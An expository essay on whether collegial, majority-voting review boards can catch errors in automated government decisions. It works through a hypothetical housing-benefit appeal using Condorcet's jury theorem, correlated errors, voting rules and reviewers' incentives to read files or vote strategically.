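# Can a Majority-Voting Review Board Supervise Automated Decisions?

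## What a collegial review board is and why one would set it over automated decisions

A collegial review board is a body of three or more members of equal standing who review cases, check one another and decide by vote. Appeal courts and benefit tribunals often take this form. An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a case, or recommends to a person who usually follows it. Governments and companies now make many such decisions and need a way to find the wrong ones, which a review board might provide.

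Suppose a man loses his job and claims housing support. A computer system compares his form with payroll records, finds a wage for the current month and refuses the claim. His former employer had paid that wage two months earlier but entered the wrong date. The man appeals, and three reviewers each read the claim, the refusal and a letter from the employer. After they discuss the case, two vote to overturn the refusal and one votes to uphold it, so the agency pays.

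The case is invented, but welfare agencies do use algorithms to determine eligibility. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, counts these agencies among the most consequential government users of such systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a ration shop in India that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The shop denied someone food, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the denial.

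Three features make the housing reviewers a collegial board. There are several of them, with equal rank, so none can give another an order. They check one another, so a member who skipped the employer's letter will probably hear about it from a colleague. They decide by majority, which lets the board reach a result even when its members disagree. A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the board's decision, given how the others voted. In the housing case, each of the two votes for the claimant was pivotal, while the dissenter could have switched sides without changing the decision.

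Other common arrangements lack at least one of these features. A single supervisor may read just as carefully, but nobody of equal rank can outvote her. In a chain of approvals, people sign in order of rank, such as the caseworker, then the team leader, then the head of the office. Each sees the earlier signatures, and the last person decides. A two-person rule, or four-eyes principle, requires two people to confirm an action separately before anyone takes it. The two may be equals, but neither can outvote the other, so the action stops if they disagree. This rule works well for actions that do great harm if taken wrongly but little if delayed. It is less suitable for reviewing a refused claim, because delay is part of the harm to the claimant.

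### What collegiality buys and what it costs

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, treated collegiality as a way to limit authority by not leaving it to one person. He distinguished two main kinds. In the older kind, several officials held the same office and each could veto the others, as the Roman consuls could. In the kind that dominates modern administration, an official act is valid only if several people decide on it together, unanimously or by majority vote. The review board belongs to this second kind, while the two-person rule is close to the first.

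Weber thought that collegiality in agencies under a higher authority served mainly to secure objectivity and integrity, and that it did so by limiting the power of individuals. He also thought collegial bodies weighed decisions more thoroughly. But he argued that they obstruct quick decisions and consistent policy, and that they divide personal responsibility, which "disappears almost entirely" in the larger ones. He believed that offices with a single head had replaced them almost everywhere for these reasons.

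A computer system can refuse thousands of claims in the time three people need to read one file, so a board can realistically take only appeals, samples or the gravest cases. Spreading responsibility across a board may be a worse problem than its slowness. At the ration shop, nobody answered for the refusal even without a board, and if a board voted in secret, each of its three members could blame the other two.

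Weber also noticed that members of collegial bodies with executive power tended not to stay equal. The leading member became pre-eminent, first in practice and then sometimes formally, as bishops and prime ministers did. He also described bodies in which one expert prepares and presents the matter and all members then vote on it. A busy review board has good reason to work this way, but two of its three members would then see the case largely through a colleague's summary, which would bring the board somewhat closer to a single supervisor. Weber argued from historical cases and measured neither the gain in thoroughness nor the loss of speed, so his account gives hypotheses about review boards rather than results.

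### Missed errors and false alarms

A reviewer can leave a wrong decision standing or overturn a correct one. The catch rate is the share of wrong automated decisions that a reviewer or board overturns, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones that it overturns. When most automated decisions are correct, the false-alarm rate can matter more than the catch rate, though people who propose human review usually have the catch rate in mind.

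In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a psychology article for general readers, uses the example of a medical AI tool that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. A rough calculation can estimate how well the doctors would separate the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. It assumes 100 patients with a yes-or-no diagnosis, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time whether or not the tool is right and who overrules the tool whenever she disagrees with it. She catches 8 of the tool's 10 errors but also overturns 18 of its 90 correct diagnoses, so the number of wrong diagnoses rises from 10 to 20.

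More generally, let *e* be the share of automated decisions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. After review the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*,

which is lower than *e* only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*. With a machine that errs in one case out of ten, the catch rate must be more than nine times the false-alarm rate. A doctor who catches 80% of the errors would have to keep her false alarms below about 9%. The same condition holds for a board if *c* and *f* stand for the rates of its majority decisions, and the case for a board is that voting might improve one rate without spoiling the other.

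The formula treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but an agency need not. If withholding rent from a man who is entitled to it is worse than paying a man who is not, the agency can accept more false alarms. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which allows the two errors to be weighted differently. By this standard, errors that overseers introduce count against them. The framework leaves each organisation to decide whether its overseers should work alone or in teams.

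Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, without checking other available evidence. Green separates two forms of it. A reviewer makes a commission error when he follows wrong advice despite contradicting evidence, as the dissenter in the housing case did if he trusted the payroll record over the employer's letter. He makes an omission error when he fails to act because the system gave no alert, for example if he never looked at an unusual payment date because the system raised no warning about it. Both errors lower the catch rate. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to discount a machine's advice even when it is more accurate, and it raises the false-alarm rate.

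### The evidence against the lone overseer

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He compared what these policies expect of people with research on what people do, and concluded that the vast majority of the evidence goes against the policies.

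People who oversee algorithms sometimes defer to them too much and sometimes override them badly. Police officers in London who oversaw a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions overrode a risk-assessment algorithm, but often to detain defendants whom it recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and in some experiments explanations of the algorithm's output made people trust it more when it was wrong. Green attributes part of the problem to a mismatch that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to catch the machine's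 mistakes.

However, Green also cites a study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The evidence therefore suggests that people cannot do this reliably, not that they cannot do it at all. In-Mind, drawing on more recent research, similarly reports that people working with an AI rarely do better than the AI alone, though there are promising exceptions.

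Green's second objection is that having a human in the process makes a flawed system look safe and provides someone to blame. This would be true even if overseers were better at the job. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies faulted the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

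Green does not propose review boards but a remedy earlier in the process, which he calls institutional oversight. An agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public or a democratically accountable body must then approve. Under that standard, a board's sponsors would have to test it like any other form of oversight, and could not cite its three members as evidence that it works. The second objection also applies to boards, because a good one could make a system seem respectable when the agency should never have bought it.

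### Distrust by numbers

The argument for boards comes from Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. He first separates overseers by when they act. First-degree overseers shape the initial decision, which could have come out differently without them. Examples are a caseworker who reads the machine's recommendation before the letter goes out and a judge who sees a risk score before ruling. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, correct decisions already made by a person or a machine. The housing board is a second-degree overseer. If the same three people had to vote before any refusal took effect, they would be first-degree overseers.

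The timing of the review affects the rates defined above. A board that hears appeals sees only the people who appeal, and Green points out that many lack the means or the knowledge to ask for a review. Such a board could overturn nearly every wrong refusal it reads and still leave most wrong refusals in place. But if people with good claims appeal more often than people with bad ones, machine errors make up a larger share of the board's cases than of the whole caseload. This raises *e*, which makes the condition *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f* easier to meet.

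Laux thinks overseers of either degree may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. A reviewer may get bored or have too little time to form her own view, and an outside auditor may go easy on a company that he hopes will hire him again. Laux proposes expecting these failings and designing the institution around them, an idea he takes from two writers on trust.

Sztompka (1997), in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, argued that democracy creates trust by institutionalising distrust. Citizens can trust officials because they have recourse to elections, courts and collective decisions if officials betray them. He added that these safeguards build the most trust when people use them sparingly, for significant breaches. The criminologist Braithwaite (1998) similarly argued that people can trust each other more in daily dealings if institutions have enough distrust built into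 their structure. His example is the jury, where having twelve jurors instead of one reflects the suspicion that some are open to corruption.

Laux derives six principles for human oversight from this literature: collective decision, justification, periodical mandates, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. Collective decision works against bad incentives. In the housing case, suppose the head of the agency wants to save money and pressures one member to uphold refusals. That member's vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. To be sure of the result, the head has to win over two people, either of whom might report the pressure.

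Having several members might also make a board more competent. If members have different backgrounds, their individual biases may cancel out when the board combines their judgements. The jury theorem, an old result about majority voting, formalizes this hope. Laux notes that two people are almost always too few for this to work, so he suggests adding a third to the EU AI Act's requirement that two people confirm certain biometric identifications.

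He counts collective decision as a remedy for wrong incentives but marks its effect on competence as doubtful. He concludes that a gain in competence is not guaranteed, because members may follow whoever speaks first, and discussion may push a group towards an extreme or amplify an error that most members already held. Much also depends on the rules, such as whether the group needs a majority or unanimity, and whether members argue before they vote or only have their separate judgements counted.

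His confidence about incentives also deserves some doubt, because it rests on an argument from democratic theory rather than on tests of review boards. The argument assumes that the members' interests differ, but three reviewers who work for the same agency under the same monthly target may favour the same outcome without anyone pressuring them. Weber saw a related problem in bodies whose members represent organised interests. He thought their decisions were compromises between their groups rather than votes in the ordinary sense.

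### Separate errors and separate motives

The case for a board therefore depends on two conditions, the first of which is that its members err independently. A shared blind spot is a kind of case on which most or all reviewers fail for the same reason. If the agency has taught all three housing reviewers that payroll records are never wrong, all three will miss the misdated wage. Error correlation is the degree to which reviewers err on the same cases, from 0 when their errors are independent to 1 when they are identical. The effective number of votes is the number of independent reviewers who would provide as much information as the actual, correlated ones. At a correlation of 1, a board of three has one effective vote. Independence is especially hard to achieve when supervising a machine, because every member starts from the same output and automation bias pushes them all in the same direction.

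The other condition is that members have separate motives. Reviewers coordinate when they align their votes through conformity, exchange of favours or agreement instead of judging the case separately. A member who votes with the chair to avoid a quarrel is coordinating, and so are two members who support each other's pet cases. A board can meet one condition and fail the other. A lawyer, a social worker and an accountant may have different blind spots but all vote to please the agency that reappoints them. Three scrupulous people with the same training may miss the same error in good faith.

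The two failures are hard to notice from outside, and hard to tell apart. A long run of unanimous votes could come from easy cases, a shared blind spot, or an agreement among the members on how to vote. To find out which, someone has to give the board cases whose right answer is already known, and compare how members judge those cases alone with how they vote together.

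## How majority voting performs when reviewers err independently and when they err together

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, calculated how often a majority would be right if its members erred independently. Later writers called the result the jury theorem. No real board meets the theorem's assumptions exactly, but it provides a benchmark. Relaxing the assumptions one at a time shows where the benefit of voting comes from and how a board can lose it.

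### The jury theorem

Suppose *k* reviewers vote on a case that has one right and one wrong answer, and *k* is odd so that they cannot tie. Each reviewer is right with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The probability that the majority is right is

*M* = Σ C(*k*, *v*) *p*ᵛ (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ᵛ, summed over every *v* greater than *k*/2,

where *v* is the number of reviewers who are right and C(*k*, *v*) is the number of ways to choose *v* people out of *k*.

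If three reviewers err independently and are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. Five such reviewers reach 94.2% and seven reach 96.7%. Condorcet's theorem states that the majority's accuracy keeps rising towards certainty as members join if each is right more than half the time, and falls towards zero if each is right less than half the time.

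To see why, suppose two reviewers join a board. They can change its decision only if the board was split by a single vote and both side with the minority. The ratio of wrong decisions corrected to right decisions overturned is *p* to 1 − *p*, or four to one for reviewers who are right 80% of the time.

A majority is also more likely to be right when it wins by a larger margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this probability as 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ) for a majority that wins by *d* votes. Fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time have a joint accuracy of 93.8% before anyone sees the votes, but 84.5% if they split 8–6. For the board of three at 80%, a unanimous decision is right 98.5% of the time. A 2–1 decision is right 80% of the time, the same as a single reviewer, because two opposing votes cancel out.

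Condorcet also assumed that all members are equally good. *More, better or different?* (2024) cites a theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding that shows how much this matters. Three reviewers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority in 78.4% of cases. Two infallible reviewers and a third who is right only 10% of the time have the same average accuracy, yet their majority is always right. Adding weaker members can also lower accuracy. If a reviewer who is right 90% of the time gains two colleagues who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right in only 79.2% of cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the best rule for independent voters gives more weight to more competent ones. A collegial board gives up this advantage by counting votes equally, but an agency would need reliable records of each member's accuracy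 to weight them.

### When everyone misses the same cases

Suppose the three reviewers all fail on the same 10% of cases and err independently on the rest. If each is still right 80% of the time overall, each must be right in 0.8/0.9 = 88.9% of the remaining cases. A majority is then right in 96.6% of those cases, or 0.9 × 96.6% = 86.9% of all cases.

| Reviewers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared blind spot on 10% of cases |
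|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 90.0% |

The shared blind spot lowers the accuracy of a three-member board by less than three percentage points, so the board is still well worth having. But with the blind spot, adding members soon brings almost no further benefit. Going from three members to seven cuts the error rate by about two thirds if errors are independent, but by only about a fifth if the reviewers share the blind spot.

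With the blind spot, the board's unanimous decisions are less reliable than its split ones, with 86.2% of unanimous decisions right, compared with 88.9% of 2–1 decisions. A case that splits the board cannot lie in the blind spot, because at least one member saw the problem. An agency that treats unanimity as proof of quality would therefore place more trust in the less reliable decisions.

A secret ballot would not make reviewers' votes independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes can be statistically dependent even when no voter influences another, though people often assume otherwise. Voters who never meet may have read the same witness report, learned the same method, or worked in the same noisy room. Such common causes usually make errors coincide, so one member's mistake is a sign that something in the case is misleading the others too.

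### Counting effective votes

The survey statistician Leslie Kish dealt with a similar problem in samples of households. Neighbours resemble one another, so a thousand interviews on ten streets reveal less about a country than a thousand scattered interviews. His formula, applied to *k* reviewers whose errors have the same correlation *r* for every pair, is

effective number of votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

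If each reviewer's answer has variance *s*², the average of *k* independent answers has variance *s*²/*k*. A correlation of *r* between answers multiplies this variance by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. The effective number of votes is the number of independent answers whose average would have the same variance, which is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a hundred reviewers provide fewer than two effective votes.

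For the blind spot above, any two reviewers are both wrong in 11.1% of cases, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Dividing the difference by the variance of a single reviewer's errors (0.8 × 0.2) gives a correlation, *r*, of about 0.44. At that correlation, three reviewers provide 1.6 effective votes, five provide 1.8, and no number of reviewers can provide more than 2.25. Nine would provide about two, the figure in the title of a 2026 paper on panels of AI evaluators, *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

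However, a board decides by majority rather than by averaging its answers, and the effective number of votes does not determine how often the majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) makes the general point that the same pairwise correlations can go with very different majority accuracies. For example, if three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.44, Kish's formula gives 1.6 effective votes, but the majority may be right in anywhere from 71.1% to 88.9% of cases, depending on how the reviewers' errors overlap.

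The range is so wide because a board of three decides wrongly when two members err, and a third error on the same case doesn't change the decision. The majority does best if shared errors always involve all three members, and worst if errors tend to come in pairs, because each pair outvotes the member who is right. The effective number of votes is therefore a useful warning sign that reviewers are alike, but an agency that wants to know the board's accuracy has to count the majority's mistakes directly.

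### How much correlation a board can stand

According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Krishna Ladha's 1992 paper on correlated votes derived conditions on average competence and overall dependence under which a majority still beats its average member. He also showed that negative dependence between groups can raise the majority's accuracy even when some voters know little, for example if lawyers tended to be right on the cases that accountants got wrong. In 1993 he modelled votes that are correlated only because they depend on a shared piece of information. The majority again beat a single voter under broad conditions, but its advantage shrank as correlation rose.

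Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, reach a less favourable result. In their model every pair of jurors has the same correlation, and there is no further tendency for three or more to err together. For a board of three, their formula for the majority's accuracy simplifies so that the gain over a single reviewer is

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)(1 − 3*r*).

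With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0, the gain is the 9.6 points found earlier. At a correlation of one third the gain is zero, and above that the board is less accurate than one of its members. Enlarging the board can lower accuracy further. If each reviewer alone is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.35, the formula gives an accuracy of 79.5% for three reviewers and 78.1% for five.

The threshold of one third corresponds to a board in which two of the three members always judge alike and the third judges independently. The two always form a majority, so the third member's vote never changes the outcome and the board is exactly as good as one reviewer. The correlation is 1 between the two who agree and 0 for each of the other two pairs, so the average is one third.

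The reason the errors coincide determines whether Ladha's result or the harsher one applies. Shared training or a shared file tends to mislead the whole board at once, and the blind-spot calculation gave a gain of almost seven points even at a correlation of 0.44. A board with two members from the same department and a third from elsewhere is closer to the identical-pair case. Both boards could have the same measured correlation, but an agency should expect a larger gain from majority voting on the first.

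Kaniovski and Zaigraev also let their jury change over time. Each juror learns and becomes more accurate up to some ceiling, but skilled jurors also agree more, and this growing consensus limits how competent they become. In the model's baseline version, juries of three or five end up less accurate than a single person who learns alone, and only juries of seven or more can end up more accurate. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions about skilled jurors, so it does not show that experienced boards decline, but it suggests that an agency should repeat its tests after a board has sat together for some years.

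Another source of correlation is a dominant member. In a classical model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates this copying into correlation coefficients, so that results about one kind of dependence can be applied to the other. Suppose the chair of a three-member board is right 80% of the time. Each colleague copies the chair half the time and otherwise judges alone with the same accuracy. The correlation is then 0.5 between the chair and each colleague and 0.25 between the two colleagues, and the majority is right in 82.4% of cases. The copying removes most of the gain from having three members.

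If members of a very large group are each right 80% of the time on their own but copy a leader in half of cases, their majority vote is no more accurate than the leader alone. When the leader is wrong, each follower is right only 40% of the time, so most followers make the same mistake. For the majority to correct the leader's errors, followers must copy in fewer than 37.5% of cases.

### The limit set by the evidence

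Reviewers who do not copy each other and share no training still usually read the same file. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, changed Condorcet's model to allow for this. Condorcet's jurors each receive a separate signal about the truth, whereas in the new model the truth produces a single body of evidence and jurors differ only in how they interpret it. Dietrich and List imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Someone who interpreted the evidence perfectly would still convict, and adding jurors would only make the jury more likely to reach the same verdict.

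Suppose the file misleads an ideal reader in 10% of cases, and each reviewer reaches the ideal reader's conclusion 80% of the time. A single reviewer is right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. The second term covers cases where a reviewer misreads a misleading file and reaches the right answer by accident. A majority of three is right in 81.7% of cases and a majority of five in 85.4%. As the board grows, its accuracy approaches 90%, the share of cases in which the file is not misleading.

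This limit applies fairly strongly to appeals against automated decisions. If the housing reviewers saw only the computer's file, which contains the payroll record with the wrong date, a careful reviewer would refuse the claim, and a larger board would refuse it more reliably. Seeing the employer's letter would help the board more than adding two members would. Dietrich and List note that courts commonly forbid jurors to look for evidence themselves. A review board that could request documents could avoid this limit.

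Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, generalise the point to all common causes of votes. They call the independence premise of Condorcet's theorem "notoriously violated" and prove that, under more defensible premises, large groups are fallible but better than small ones. Their argument starts from a conflict between Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and competence, which can seldom both be defended for the same set of cases. Reviewers' errors become independent if we hold fixed everything that influences them all, such as the evidence and their training. But on some cases defined this narrowly, such as claims with a misdated wage, every reviewer will be more likely to be wrong than right.

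They therefore replace the requirement of competence on every case with a weaker one. A reviewer's chance of being right varies from case to case, and for any given amount, it must exceed one half by that amount at least as often as it falls short by it. The majority's accuracy then increases with the size of the group, approaching the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the right answer plus half the share in which they favour neither answer.

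Discussion among the members is one of these common influences, and it tends to make their votes more alike. But it also lets each member learn what the others noticed. Suppose three reviewers talk until they always agree, and this raises each one's accuracy from 80% to 90%. They effectively cast a single vote, but it is right slightly more often than the majority vote of three independent reviewers with 80% accuracy, which is right 89.6% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the claim that deliberation usually improves competence as a conjecture and, like Laux, raises the concern that deliberation sometimes spreads errors instead.

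### Accuracy on the machine's mistakes

All these calculations use a reviewer's overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of how well they supervise a machine. If a computer system decides 98% of claims correctly, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is also right 98% of the time but catches none of its errors.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 automated decisions, 200 are wrong. Each reviewer catches 40% of the wrong decisions and falsely flags 5% of the correct ones, and reviewers err independently within each of these two groups. One reviewer correctly judges 80 wrong decisions and 9,310 correct ones, for an overall accuracy of 93.9%, far above one half. A majority vote of three raises accuracy to 98.0% but lowers the catch rate. All three reviewers catch a given error with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 28.8%, so the board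 catches 35.2% of errors. A board of five catches 31.7%. A very large board would catch almost no errors and raise almost no false alarms, so its accuracy would be about 98%, the same as the automated system's without review.

This result is consistent with Condorcet's theorem. The version game theorists commonly use requires each voter to be right more often than wrong in every possible state of the world, such as guilt and innocence. These reviewers meet that requirement when the machine is right but not when it is wrong. If each reviewer independently caught 60% of the machine's errors, a majority of three would catch 64.8%.

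The 40% figure is only an illustration, but there are reasons to expect low catch rates. A record that led the computer to a wrong decision may mislead reviewers too, and automation bias makes them more likely to accept that decision. When most reviewers miss an error, a reviewer who notices it will usually be outvoted.

Independence can therefore lower a board's catch rate. Three identical reviewers would catch 40% of the errors, while three independent ones would catch 35.2%. In Kaniovski and Zaigraev's formula, the factor 2*p* − 1 is negative when *p* is below one half, so correlation reduces the loss. Independence still helps reduce the number of correct decisions that are overturned. If 3% of the correct decisions look wrong to every reviewer, and their other false alarms are independent, a majority of three wrongly overturns about 306 decisions. Without the shared false alarms, it would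 overturn about 71.

Even the average catch rate can mislead, because some errors are easier to spot than others. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of one half of the machine's errors and 10% of the other half. The average is still 40%, but a majority of three now catches 40.6%. As the board grows, its catch rate approaches 50%, because it catches nearly all of the easier errors and almost none of the harder ones. An agency that plants known errors to test its reviewers should therefore record who caught which error, because it can't tell from the average alone whether a larger board would catch more errors or fewer.

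### Majority, unanimity or a single objection

A board can use rules other than majority voting. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared ways for an organisation to screen projects of unknown quality. In their hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, because a project that one screener rejects can still go to another. A committee requires some fixed number of approvals. The same screeners approve more projects, both good and bad, in a polyarchy than in a hierarchy.

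For a review board, the "project" is overturning an automated decision. The board is a hierarchy if all three members must agree to overturn it, and a polyarchy if any one member can. The results below are for the same 10,000 decisions, with a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Who must vote to overturn | Wrong decisions caught (of 200) | Correct decisions overturned (of 9,800) | Wrong decisions after review |
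|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| A single reviewer | 80 | 490 | 610 |
| Any one of three | 157 | 1,398 | 1,441 |
| A majority of three | 70 | 71 | 201 |
| All three | 13 | 1 | 188 |

If both kinds of error count equally, only unanimity leaves fewer wrong decisions than no review. When one decision in fifty is wrong, review reduces the total only if the catch rate is more than 49 times the false-alarm rate. The ratio is 48.6 for the majority and 8 for the single reviewer. The majority is still much better than the single reviewer, with about 10 fewer catches but 419 fewer false alarms.

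With these rates, unanimity is best if leaving a wrong refusal in place is less than about 1.2 times as bad as overturning a correct one. A majority is best from there up to about 15 times, and beyond that a single objection should be enough to overturn a decision. A lone reviewer is never the best choice. But this comparison leaves out labour, and three people who read every case do three times the work of one. If they could read only a third of the cases, their majority would catch about 23 errors and wrongly overturn about 24 decisions, while one person reading every case would catch 80 and wrongly overturn 490.

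The agency could also take a second look at split votes before they take effect, which would cover nearly all the false alarms. The board overturned about 127 decisions by 2–1 votes, and the machine was right in about 70 of them. It overturned 14 unanimously, and the machine was right in about one. Earlier, a 2–1 decision was as reliable as a single reviewer. Here, a 2–1 vote to overturn is right less than half the time because so few of the machine's decisions were wrong to begin with.

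These figures assume that reviewers vote according to their own judgment of the case, but a reviewer who considers when her vote would decide the outcome may have reason to vote differently. The voting rules differ less when reviewers' errors are correlated. If the reviewers are identical, every rule for a three-member board gives the same result as a single reviewer. With the mixture of easier and harder errors described above, requiring only one objection catches about 124 of the 200 errors, compared with 157 when reviewers err independently, because most of the harder errors get past all three reviewers.

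### Votes on reasons and votes on outcomes

A board that uses majority rule still has to choose what to vote on. Suppose the housing claimant is entitled to support only if he had no wage this month and holds a valid tenancy. Three reviewers judge both conditions, and each draws the correct conclusion from her own answers.

| | No wage this month? | Valid tenancy? | Pay the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
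| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, a majority finds that the claimant meets it, but a majority also votes to refuse him, even though no reviewer has contradicted herself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox. This is awkward for a board that has to give reasons, as Laux proposes, because an accurate summary of its findings would support the opposite decision.

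A review board can avoid a contradiction between its votes on the conditions and its vote on the outcome by voting only on the conditions and letting the outcome follow. This is called the premise-based procedure. In the conclusion-based procedure, the board votes only on the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which procedure finds the right outcome more often depends, roughly, on whether members are better at judging the conditions or the outcome itself. It may also matter that the board decides correctly for the right reasons, as it does in court.

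Suppose each reviewer judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other condition and of her colleagues. If the claimant meets both conditions, each reviewer gets both right, and so votes to pay, with probability 0.64. A majority vote on the outcome then pays him in 70.5% of cases. If the board votes on each condition separately, the majority is right on each with probability 0.896, so he is paid in 0.896² = 80.3% of cases. The two procedures disagree in 9.8% of cases, so in this example the dilemma would affect about one entitled claimant in ten.

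When a claimant meets one condition but fails the other, and so is not entitled, the board wrongly pays him in 9.3% of cases if it votes on the conditions and in 6.9% if it votes on the outcome. Voting on the conditions therefore raises both the catch rate for wrong refusals and the false-alarm rate, much as a less demanding voting rule would. The board should settle on one procedure before it hears any cases. Otherwise a chair who knows how her colleagues see each condition could pick the procedure that gives the result she wants.

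## What theory says about effort, reputation and collusion among reviewers

The calculations so far assumed that each reviewer reads the case and votes according to what she finds. But reading takes time, and a vote can affect the reviewer's career as well as the claimant. Economists and political scientists have therefore modelled committee members as choosing how hard to work and how to vote based on what they expect their colleagues to do. Small changes in these models' assumptions reverse some of the results.

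### Whether to read the file

Suppose half of the refusals that reach a housing board on appeal are wrong. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes reading a file judges it correctly 80% of the time, and one who guesses without reading is right half the time. She cares enough about claimants that she would spend 400 minutes to get a decision right rather than wrong. If she decides alone, reading raises her chance of being right by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.3 × 400 = 120 minutes to her, so she reads.

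On a board, her reading changes the decision only if her vote is pivotal, which under majority rule means that the others split evenly. She therefore reads only if the chance of an even split, times the 120 minutes, exceeds the 30 minutes that reading takes. If the others all read, the figures are as follows.

| Members | Chance that the others split evenly | Value of reading, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
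| 1 | 100% | 120 |
| 3 | 32.0% | 38.4 |
| 5 | 15.4% | 18.4 |
| 7 | 8.2% | 9.8 |

A board of three passes this test, but a board of five fails it. Some of the five will stop reading, which makes reading more worthwhile for the rest, and with these numbers the board settles at three members who read and two who don't. If those two guess at random, the majority is right in 82.4% of cases, which is worse than the 89.6% for a board of three. If they instead uphold the machine's decision, the board corrects a wrong refusal only when all three readers vote to overturn it, which happens 51.2% of the time if they vote according to their own reading.

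Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, analyses a committee whose identical members pay for information and then vote. Each member bears the full cost of their information but shares the benefit, so members gather less than would be best for the group. A good voting rule must therefore motivate members to gather information as well as combine their votes. Persico finds that a rule requiring a large majority, or unanimity, to overturn the status quo can be optimal only if each member's information is accurate enough.

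The chance of being pivotal helps explain this result. On a board of five that must be unanimous to overturn a refusal, a member's vote matters only if the other four all vote to overturn. When the refusal is wrong, this happens in 65.6% of cases if each colleague is right 90% of the time, but in only 13.0% if each is right 60% of the time. Members of a poorly informed board would rarely affect the decision, so they have little reason to look for more information.

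An agency could pay reviewers for their effort, but payment doesn't remove the limit on the board's size. *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada) models a population that delegates a decision to a committee and can pay its members. In the model, the committee must be small to maximise the chance of a right choice, whether or not the costs of gathering information are private.

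These models probably understate how much some reviewers read. A member who takes pride in her work, or fears that a colleague will ask about a letter she hasn't opened, has a reason to read even when her vote is unlikely to matter. These motives are probably weakest when the board works through a long list of routine cases without discussing them.

When errors are rare, even a single reviewer has less incentive to read the files. If the machine is wrong in only 2% of cases, reading a file is worth at most 0.02 × 400 = 8 minutes more than upholding the decision unread, even to a reviewer who never misjudges a file. At least 7.5% of the decisions would have to be wrong before she had reason to spend half an hour on each. If an agency sends its board random samples of mostly correct decisions, the members may therefore read little, whereas appeals or planted errors would give them more to find.

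### When an honest vote is a mistake

A reviewer who has read the file carefully may still have reason to vote against her own reading of it. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, point out that most proofs of the theorem assume sincere voting, in which each member votes as if she were deciding alone. They show that even if all members want the same outcome, sincere voting need not be a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour.

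For example, suppose 30% of appealed refusals are wrong, and each of three reviewers independently catches 40% of the wrong ones and falsely flags 5% of the correct ones. If a reviewer sees no problem in a file, the chance that the refusal is wrong falls to 21%, so she would uphold it if she were deciding alone. But her vote matters only if one colleague votes to overturn and the other to uphold. Reviewers rarely flag a correct refusal, so a split between her colleagues is evidence of an error. If they vote sincerely, the chance that the refusal is wrong when they split is 58%, even though she saw no problem. She should therefore vote to overturn.

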